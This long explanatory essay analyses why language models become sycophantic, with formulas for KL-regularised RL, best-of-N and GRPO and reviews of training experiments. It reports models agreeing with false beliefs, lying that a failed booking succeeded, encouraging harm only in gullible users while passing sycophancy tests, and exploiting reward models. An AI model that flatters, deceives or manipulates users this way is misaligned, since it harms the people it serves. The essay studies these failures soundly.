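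The Stanford experiments suggest that people also mistake agreement for good judgement. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed their views. One experiment presented the same advice in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one, and the style made no significant difference to ratings of quality. Participants therefore seem to have been rewarding the verdict in their favour more than a friendly tone.

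People also rate advice before they find out how it works out, so their ratings can't reflect harm they haven't yet recognised. In the Claude data, conversations that risked leading users to act against their own values received above-average ratings. Where there were signs that users had already done so, ratings fell well below average, often because those users expressed regret. Some had sent messages that the model drafted and then told it that the words did not feel like their own. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they had not noticed that it was false.

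If shared misconceptions are a major cause, the choice of raters should matter. People whose prompts contain a mistake usually believe it, while an independent rater may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from others. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it.

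The existing evidence is mixed. The difference on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters rated answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models, instructions and raters, any of which could explain the gap. In the misconception test, the independent crowdworkers mostly preferred corrections, which also fits, but nobody asked people who held the misconceptions to rate the same answers.

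The Stanford results fit less well, since personal involvement did not increase the preference for the sycophantic model. Participants discussing their own conflicts rated its quality 0.46 points higher, while those imagining someone else's dilemma rated it 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 in another. The comparison is loose, though, because participants in the imagined dilemmas were asked to take the user's side and read a single reply instead of having a conversation.

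A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could collect prompts that contain mistakes, generate one answer to each that agrees with the mistake and one that corrects it, and have both the prompt's writer and a stranger choose between them. If the conjecture is right, writers would choose the agreeing answer more often than strangers would. The question matters in practice because almost all ratings in a chat product, whether from thumbs-up buttons or choices between paired answers, come from the people who wrote the prompts.

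### Agreement before anyone rates an answer

A rival explanation is that models pick up much of the tendency earlier, from the text on which they first learn to predict words. In 2022 tests, Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy was about as common in models with no reinforcement learning as in models with various amounts of it. They suggested that the models had learned it from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. If someone introduces themselves as a committed conservative and then asks about taxes, an agreeable reply may be the most likely continuation, and a model could predict it without having been rewarded for pleasing anyone.

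Sycophancy varies between models. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found in 2023 that large models became more sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, which involves no approval ratings. Several of OpenAI's early base models showed no sycophancy on one of the tests that Perez and colleagues had used, while some of its fine-tuned models were strongly sycophantic. Learning from text alone can therefore make a model sycophantic, but it does not always do so, and fine-tuning can increase sycophancy without any reward for approval.

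Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection to the claim that approval signals create sycophancy from nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that they strengthen it. Reinforcement learning works on answers a model already gives, so if a model never agreed with mistaken users, raters would have no such answers to reward. Earlier training can lead a model to agree with mistaken users, and raters' preferences then affect whether it does so more or less often.

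Sycophancy learned from web text is also becoming harder to separate from sycophancy caused by approval ratings. Since about 2023, the web text used to train new models has included many conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. If approval ratings made those assistants more sycophantic, a new model could learn the habit from their conversations before anyone rated its own answers. A test of that model before reinforcement learning would find sycophancy already present, even though approval ratings of earlier models had helped cause it.

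## How does training turn a slight preference into a strong habit?

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards high-scoring answers rather than reproducing the proportions in which people chose them. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically how this can make a slight preference for agreement grow. In their analysis, the habit can grow even when the reward model's scores describe people's preferences perfectly.

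### From choices to scores

Read backwards, the Bradley–Terry formula turns a choice rate into a difference in score:

score of A − score of B = ln(share who chose A / share who chose B)

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the weakest preference for agreement in the Community Alignment dataset, where the more agreeable answer won 52.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. That win rate gives log-odds of ln(0.525 / 0.475), or about 0.10. The 59% win rate in the other two datasets gives 0.36. Both rates combine true and false claims, so the log-odds for mistaken users alone could be higher, lower or even negative.

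The reward gap for a prompt is the average of such differences over all pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this holds exactly if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data. Comparisons between two agreeing answers can't create a gap.

### The policy that training aims for

With the penalty for drift, training at optimisation strength beta (β) maximises

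average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the policy's own answers. A large beta reduces the penalty for distance.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. If the policy is already the best possible, no such move can improve the total, so every answer must offer the same return at the margin. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short calculation. In the notation used here, its condition is

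reward − (1/β) × [ln(new probability / starting probability) + 1] = the same constant for every answer

Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that every agreeing answer to a prompt scores D points more than every correction. Dividing the probability of agreeing by the probability of correcting removes Z and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

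new odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(βD)

A small reward gap can have a large effect because the gap is in the exponent. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe the general property that linear differences in reward lead to exponential differences in probability. If two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged.

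A model that agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time has odds of agreeing of 0.25. With a gap of 0.10, a beta of 1 multiplies those odds by 1.1, which raises agreement to about 22%. A beta of 10 multiplies the original odds by 2.7, which raises agreement to 40%, and a beta of 40 multiplies them by about 55, which raises it to 93%. The table also includes a stronger preference for agreement and an equally slight preference for corrections.

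| Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% of the time | +0.10 | 22% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 59% of the time | +0.36 | 26% | 90% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 47.5% of the time | −0.10 | 18% | 8% | 3% | 0.5% |

Imitation would have a much smaller effect. Suppose developers drew random pairs of answers from the same model, had people choose one from each pair, and trained a new model only to copy the chosen answers. About a third of the pairs would contain one answer that agrees and one that doesn't, and people would choose the agreeing answer in just over half of those. The new model would agree 20.8% of the time, up from 20%.

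In the bottom row of the table, people slightly prefer corrections, and the same training almost eliminates agreement with mistakes. The mechanism therefore has no built-in bias towards flattery.

### How strongly developers optimise

Published values of beta vary widely. Developers usually report the weight on the penalty, which is 1 divided by beta as defined here. Many call that weight beta, so a small beta in their papers corresponds to a large beta in this section.

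*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people rated InstructGPT's results most highly when OpenAI trained it with a penalty weight of around 0.01 to 0.02, which is a beta of 50 to 100. Results were poor with a weight of 2 and with no penalty. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to the company's training software, lists 0.01 as light and 0.1 as strong, and recommends starting at 0.05. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the same 0.05 for open-instruct, an open library for post-training. A beta between 10 and 100 is therefore ordinary. In the worked example, a beta in that range raises agreement from 20% to between 40% and nearly 100%.

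These conversions need care because beta is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as a tenfold change in beta, and developers often rescale scores before training. The conversion is simpler for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, because its implied rewards are already on the Bradley–Terry scale. DPO aims for the same ideal policy. Swift, a toolkit for fine-tuning models, sets beta to 0.1 by default, and at that setting the ideal policy in the example would agree 40% of the time.

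Some developers now use no penalty. Lambert reports that the makers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 don't include one. In the formula, having no penalty is the same as an unlimited beta, so any positive gap would eventually take agreement to 100%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why by comparing two policies. The difference in how close they are to the starting model is fixed, while optimisation strength multiplies the difference in their rewards. As the strength grows, even a tiny advantage in reward eventually outweighs any amount of drift.

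*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policies that collapse onto a few outcomes. It attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. In the paper's idealised version of training, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with training time. Without a penalty, the length of the training run largely determines how far that ratio shifts, as beta does in the formula.

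Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model because it works on the model's own answers, as Lambert explains. Developers have dropped the penalty mainly for reasoning and tool use, where a program can often check the result. But if they added an approval signal to such a run, one of the usual restraints on that signal would be missing.

### Choosing the best of several answers

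Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so it favours high-scoring answers without reinforcement learning. Developers can use it to answer users directly or to select examples for further fine-tuning. Shapira and colleagues show that it multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer. This formula is exact, whereas the formula with beta describes an ideal that real training only approaches.

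Only rank matters here. Suppose several answers to a prompt are equally good by every other measure, and approval puts the agreeing ones ahead by a hair. An agreeing answer will win unless all N answers are corrections:

rate after selection = 1 − (1 − starting rate)^N

A model that agrees 20% of the time would agree 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% of the time with N = 16. These rates are the same whether agreeing answers score higher by 0.001 or by 10.

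The effect is much weaker if the answers differ in other ways too. If those other differences give scores a normal distribution, and agreeing answers score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average, choosing the best of 16 answers raises agreement from 20% to only about 23%. An excellent answer that corrects the user will often beat a mediocre one that agrees, and vice versa, so a small advantage for agreement seldom determines which answer is chosen.

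### When the other rewards are tied

A common training algorithm makes ties even more important. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training compares each answer with the rest of the group. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the formula:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely. Because it is divided by the standard deviation, it stays the same when all the gaps between scores grow or shrink in proportion. Suppose four answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. Their average is 0.8025 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so the last answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others has −0.5. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages. An extra 0.01 for approval can therefore affect training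 as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but this barely reduces the advantage unless the scores are almost identical. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001, which would lower the advantage of 1.5 only to about 1.47.

Giving approval a small weight doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows why, using a group of answers that all earn the main reward and a side reward with a small weight. Subtracting the average removes the main reward, and the weight cancels because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. When the main reward differs within the group, the weight generally doesn't cancel. If four answers score 1.01, 1.00, 0 and 0, where the extra 0.01 again comes from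 approval, the advantages of the two good answers differ by only 0.017, compared with 2 in the tied group.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in a variant of GRPO that scales each reward separately before adding them up. In one example, eight answers are all correct, but one does worse on a side reward such as length. That answer gets a combined score of −2.47, whether it lost 0.01 points or 0.5. In a group where four answers are wrong and the other four earn full marks on everything, each wrong answer gets −1.87. Training can therefore penalize a correct answer for a trivial difference in length more than it penalizes a wrong answer in another group.

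Such ties were common in one real training run, where every answer was correct in 16% of the maths groups towards the end. When Leng and colleagues trained the same model without the side rewards, it scored 7.9 points higher on maths but 5.3 points lower on writing. The side rewards were for length and, in writing, for a reward model's score. None were for users' approval, but the arithmetic would be the same if they were.

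Li, Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in a system that recommends films. When the reward was the share of Reddit users who had suggested a title, a single vote out of 40 could get the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One training run with this reward went badly wrong, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its answers. They describe the inflated vote as a worst case.

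To see what the division does over a whole training run, suppose that agreement is the only thing that makes one answer score higher than another. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 and found a formula for successive rounds. In the notation used here, it is

new odds = starting odds × e^(β / √(p(1 − p)))

where p is the rate in the previous round. From a rate of 20% and with a beta of only 1, agreement settles at about 68%. If the reward for agreeing were 0.01 instead of 1, it would still settle at 68%, apart from the effect of the stabiliser. Without the division, a reward of 0.01 would raise agreement from 20% to about 20.2%. Mroueh also proves that the final rate is always higher than the starting rate.

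Not every developer divides by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO drops this step. Thinking Machines also omits it, because dividing would give prompts with little variation in reward a disproportionate influence on training. Without this step, the answer that scored 0.81 would have an advantage of 0.0075, a hundredth of what it would have as the only correct answer in its group. The company's software can also discard groups whose scores are all identical, but a difference of 0.01 is enough to keep a group in.

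These calculations suggest that approval is likely to matter most when the other rewards don't separate the answers. When a user gets a date wrong and a grader knows the right one, correctness usually separates them, and a slight preference for agreement has little effect. Ties are more likely when the user wants an opinion of a poem, a business plan or their side of a quarrel, because graders have no answer key. Ties can also occur on factual questions if the grader misses the user's mistake and gives the same score to an answer that endorses it and one that corrects it.

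### When the habit does not grow

In practice, the reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections varies. In the general case, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement grows on a prompt when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. When β is small, this comparison depends on the average rewards. As β increases, it depends more on the few highest rewards in each group.

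A reward model that scores corrections above agreement on most prompts can still make a model more sycophantic if optimisation is strong enough. Suppose, roughly in line with the public reward models described earlier, that the gap is +0.10 on 35% of prompts and −0.10 on the rest, and that the model starts with a 20% agreement rate on all of them. At a beta of 10, overall agreement falls slightly, to 19.6%. At a beta of 40, it rises to 33%, because the model now agrees nearly all the time on prompts where agreement scores higher and almost never on the others. The overall rate is therefore close to the share of prompts where agreement scores higher.

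Growth is also slow when the model is already nearly certain how to answer. If p is the starting rate of agreement, weak optimisation raises it by approximately β × D × p(1 − p). With a gap D of 0.10 and a β of 1, agreement rises by 1.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 20%, but by only 0.01 percentage points from 0.1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect practically disappears when a model is confident in its answer regardless of what the user believes.

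A low starting rate keeps agreement rare under weak optimisation but not under strong optimisation. By the formula for the odds, a model that starts out agreeing 0.1% of the time would agree 5% of the time at a beta of 40 and 96% at a beta of 100. Real training also offers some protection, because a model has to give an answer before training can reward it. At a starting rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in 100 groups of eight answers would contain an agreeing one.

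A few agreeing answers with very low scores can make the gap negative even if people usually prefer agreement. Suppose every correction scores 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the gap isn't always positive when agreement wins most comparisons.

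In this example, however, the penalty keeps agreement from rising only while beta is below about 0.1. Above that, training drops the gushing answers and produces more of the mild ones. At a beta of 10, agreement has risen from 20% to 93%. Raters who punish only blatant flattery may end up with a model that flatters more subtly.

Unusually good corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose all agreeing answers score 0.1 and most corrections score 0, but one correction in 100 is so clear that it scores 0.5. Agreement rises from 20% to 27% at a beta of 5, falls back to about 22% at a beta of 10 and practically disappears at 40. The excellent correction is rare at first, but strong optimisation makes it the usual answer. The same would happen with a very persuasive endorsement if that were the rare high-scoring answer.

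All these results assume ideal training, with a reward model that has unlimited data and a policy that can take any form. Real reward models make errors, and for slight preferences those errors matter a great deal. If people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a positive gap only when the preference for agreement is larger than

average error in the predicted choice rate / (δ(1 − δ))

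where every choice rate, real or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ. If those rates run from 20% to 80%, a preference worth 0.10 is large enough only if the reward model's average error is below 1.6 percentage points. In an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences, people's choices favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward model favours corrections by 0.07.

Slight preferences may still have an effect in practice, but the theory can't predict from a slight preference alone whether agreement will rise or fall. Developers would have to measure the gap in the reward model they use. In Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, agreement moved in the direction that the measured gap predicted.

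### When the score stops tracking what people want

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, the improvement by the stand-in's standard followed a simple curve:

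improvement = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The improvement is greatest when d is a/(2b) and falls to zero when d reaches a/b.

The problem still limited training three years later. Guo and colleagues could use rules to check answers in maths and code, but not in tasks such as writing. They warn that when a model assigns the reward, the policy becomes more likely to exploit that model's weaknesses as training goes on, so they ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable signal. Lambert likewise considers rewards that a program can verify much less prone to over-optimisation, which helps explain why some developers have dropped the KL penalty.

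Over-optimisation and the growth of sycophancy can happen in the same training run, but they have different causes. Over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward model, and people end up liking the answers less than the scores predict. In Shapira and colleagues' account, sycophancy can grow even when the scores are right, because people like the agreeing answers slightly more. A developer who stopped training when users' ratings peaked would avoid over-optimisation but could still release a sycophantic model. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, since it would learn the raters' preference for agreement more accurately. Developers would have to change the reward, for example by subtracting points for agreeing with a false claim.

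## How much growth have training experiments measured?

Training experiments have mostly measured modest growth in sycophancy and related habits, often a few percentage points. Some rare habits, however, became three or four times as common. Only one of the experiments described here trained a model on reactions from real users, and it did not test for sycophancy. The others used simulated users, AI judges, rewritten conversations or existing public models. These methods make harmful answers easier to measure but are a weaker guide to how commercial products behave.

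### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to leave a heart, which they do on about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when Meta trains a model to earn more of these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. New users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings. Neither figure shows that pleasing replies made people stay, since people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to rate replies well and to keep using it.

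The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, 100,000 of which had received one. The model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave to replies on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone or style.

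They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on a reward for safety, both based on experts' judgements, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

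| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28%, or 280 extra hearts per million messages, with the higher one. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many. The larger increase is much more certain, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

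Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. When a user expressed gratitude, the original model's reply included a wish for a wonderful rest of the day, while a higher-scoring reply included one for "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

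The model also learned to say goodbye. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they were linked with retention, but people also often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

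This habit is the best available measurement of growth from a real approval signal, because we know the size of both the preference and the habit. A model that only imitated the messages with hearts would say "bye" about twice as often as before, or in roughly 1.4% of replies. The trained versions said it in 2.0% and 2.8%. Training therefore exaggerated the preference, as the theory predicts when a model is trained for high scores. The comparison is rough because it assumes that "bye" was about as common in the training data as in the original model's replies.

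The habit grew much less than the formula for ideal training predicts, though. If training had added up the three rewards on every prompt, tripling the weight on hearts would have cubed the multiplier on the odds. The lower weight multiplied the odds of a "bye" by 2.8, so the higher one should have multiplied them by about 22, putting a farewell in nearly 14% of replies, but the actual multiplier was 4. Meta used separate prompts for each reward, which may have restrained the habit, and choosing from only four answers limits how much one round of training can change the model.

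The drops in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report, 4% and 16%, have no clear meaning as percentages, because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two scores can still be interpreted. If Meta didn't rescale the scores, a drop of 0.25 points means that the original model's answer would beat the new model's about 56% of the time on a typical prompt. Against the version with the lower weight, it would win about 52% of the time. These are the reward model's estimates of what annotators would prefer, and Meta's users may have judged differently.

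Nobody tested whether the versions trained on hearts agreed with more false claims. A reward model that can't distinguish true replies from false ones does little to encourage a model to correct users, but the helpfulness reward may have encouraged it. The experiment shows that a small weight on approval can change a model's manner and that a surface habit can become stronger than the preference behind it, but not whether the model's judgement changed too.

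### When a warmer tone costs accuracy

Changing a model's manner may also affect its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the version of the 2025 warmth study described earlier that was published in *Nature*, with slightly revised figures. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and checked the models' factual accuracy. Two passes through this small collection produced most of the increase in warmth.

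The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which fits only some of the models and conditions.

The researchers then added a false belief to each question. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they thought it was London. This made both the original and the warm models less accurate, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. The difference was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. It was 6.8 points when the question contained neither a belief nor an emotion, so most of the increase was a general loss of accuracy, as in the 2025 version.

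The user's emotion affected the difference between warm and original models even when the user stated no belief. The difference widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

The controls make this stronger evidence than a comparison of two models. Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the main effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points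 on the knowledge test.

Using a system prompt to tell a model to be warm, with no extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When the question contained a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. Because the effect also appeared without extra training, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one training method.

The models in this study learned warmth by copying examples, all of them warm, without any approval signal, so the study can't show how a slight preference grows. It does suggest that the change of tone at Meta could have had a harmful effect that Meta did not measure. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone, while Meta gave helpfulness more than twice the weight of hearts even in its most extreme version, and annotators who reward helpfulness usually reward correct answers too.

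### Rewards that favour agreement

Two experiments measured agreement itself. One began with the test of public reward models described earlier. Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to write both agreeing answers and corrections, and found that the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones were no better at rewarding corrections.

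The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, without instructing it to agree or correct. Choosing from more answers made the winning answer sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

Part of this result is guaranteed, because best-of-N selects high-scoring answers, so it will select agreement if agreement scores higher. The useful finding is that the gap in scores between answers one model wrote under instruction predicted what would happen to a second model's ordinary answers. A developer could therefore check a reward model for this problem before training anything on it.

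Shapira and colleagues also compared a public Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This is evidence about training rather than selection, but it is weaker because the researchers did not run the training themselves and had no version trained with a different reward. The result is a little surprising, since the reward favoured corrections on most of the prompts they measured. Strong optimisation could explain it, as in the earlier worked example, or the model's developers may have used a reward that favoured agreement more often.

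Style may explain part of the gap. An answer that supports the user may also sound more assured or encouraging, and a reward model may score it higher for that reason. The researchers did not control for length or tone. Some of the questions are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one of three prompts that they drew at random, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing does no harm.

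Bhattacharjee and colleagues controlled the reward by choosing 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and having Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewarded its opposite, such as a willingness to disagree. In each training run, an AI judge scored answers from 1 to 5 using one rubric, and the researchers used GRPO to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B on the scores. They did 41 runs, one for each of these 40 rubrics and one with a neutral rubric for comparison.

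The runs that rewarded a value ended with more inappropriate agreement than the runs that rewarded its opposite, for all 20 values. The average gap grew throughout training:

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

At step 1,000, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.89% with the neutral rubric. It was about 2 points higher (39.88%) with the rubrics that rewarded the values and about 1 point lower (36.93%) with those that rewarded their opposites. The gap between the values and their opposites was still widening when training stopped, so its eventual size is unknown. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. For most individual rubrics, the model's average agreeableness score was too close to the neutral model's to tell them apart with confidence. The evidence for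 an effect is the consistent direction of the gap across 20 pairs.

This is a modest effect, especially given how the researchers chose the values. They used a language model to search 3,602 labels, from a catalogue of values in real conversations with AI, for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. In the final screening, the model compared a sycophantic answer with a better one in each of 20 scenarios. For every value that passed, it predicted that a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer the sycophantic answer in at least 17 scenarios. A strong predicted preference for sycophancy led to a small change in behaviour, which is roughly the opposite of a small reward producing a strong habit.

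The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random. Some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while others, such as realistic expectations and clinical precision, reduced it. The main result therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that rubrics usually do.

The short training may partly explain the small effect. Each step used 128 answers, eight to a prompt, so 1,000 steps covered about 16,000 prompts, or roughly half the training set. Many of those prompts probably contained nothing false for the model to endorse. The judge's whole-number scores may also have produced many ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores. A longer run with a finer scoring scale might have shown a larger gap. The experiment also used only one small model.

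### Simulated audiences and susceptible users

Approval can also come from an audience choosing between competing messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, who each chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. The simpler training method taught the models to imitate the message most of the audience preferred, and a second method also taught them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false claims and other harmful content.

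The most striking result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6% after the second kind of training, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. If the model wrote one post for each of the 1,024 test articles, the number of false posts rose from about 17 to 49. One of them changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The trained model's posts won 57.5% of contests against the original model's.

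Most other faults also increased, by between 0.09 and 3.32 percentage points, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But the share of Llama's social media posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the second method, while its posts still won slightly more than half of their contests. A model can therefore learn to please an audience without becoming less truthful, at least on one measure.

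The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama with a 22.3% increase in disinformation for a different model, Qwen. This mismatch doesn't exaggerate the result, because Llama's own election disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41%, a relative increase of 26.2%.

Even if every false post had beaten every accurate one, selecting the winner of each pair for the model to imitate would by itself have raised Qwen's rate of false posts only from 1.66% to about 3.3%. The simpler training method raised it to 4.0% and the other to 4.8%. The model may have learned a general tendency to embellish from the winning posts, but there were so few false posts that the excess could be due to chance.

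El and Zou also tested one of their trained models with real people. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, participants chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers. Training had raised the share of its pitches with false claims only from 2.28% to 2.60%. That increase is too small to explain the lead, so deception looks more like a by-product of training here than the reason for its success, and people must mostly have liked something else about the pitches.

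In these contests, every model wrote a single message for the whole audience, but an assistant that knows whom it is talking to can treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in an earlier simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations with simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, users gave bad ratings when the model told them about a booking system error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

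In the most important test, simulated users asked for help with problems such as drug use or anger. Only 2% of them gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model could read a memory that described each user's character, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% while treating everyone else normally.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two nearly identical versions of a user called Mateo, who has yelled at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the memory described Mateo as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model called his staff and family "weak and incompetent".

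The formula for ideal training helps explain how this can happen, because it applies to each prompt separately and the user's memory is part of the prompt. Harmful answers can therefore become almost certain for one group without becoming more common for anyone else. If 2% of users went from never receiving harmful answers to always receiving them, the overall rate would rise by only 2 percentage points, about as much as the value rubrics added in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. A small average increase could therefore mean that every user receives slightly worse answers, or that a few receive terrible ones.

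Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, but these missed the change. On one sycophancy test, the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 before training. Even a model trained only on susceptible users often scored little worse than the original. The tests didn't include the kinds of users and memories that triggered the harmful answers.

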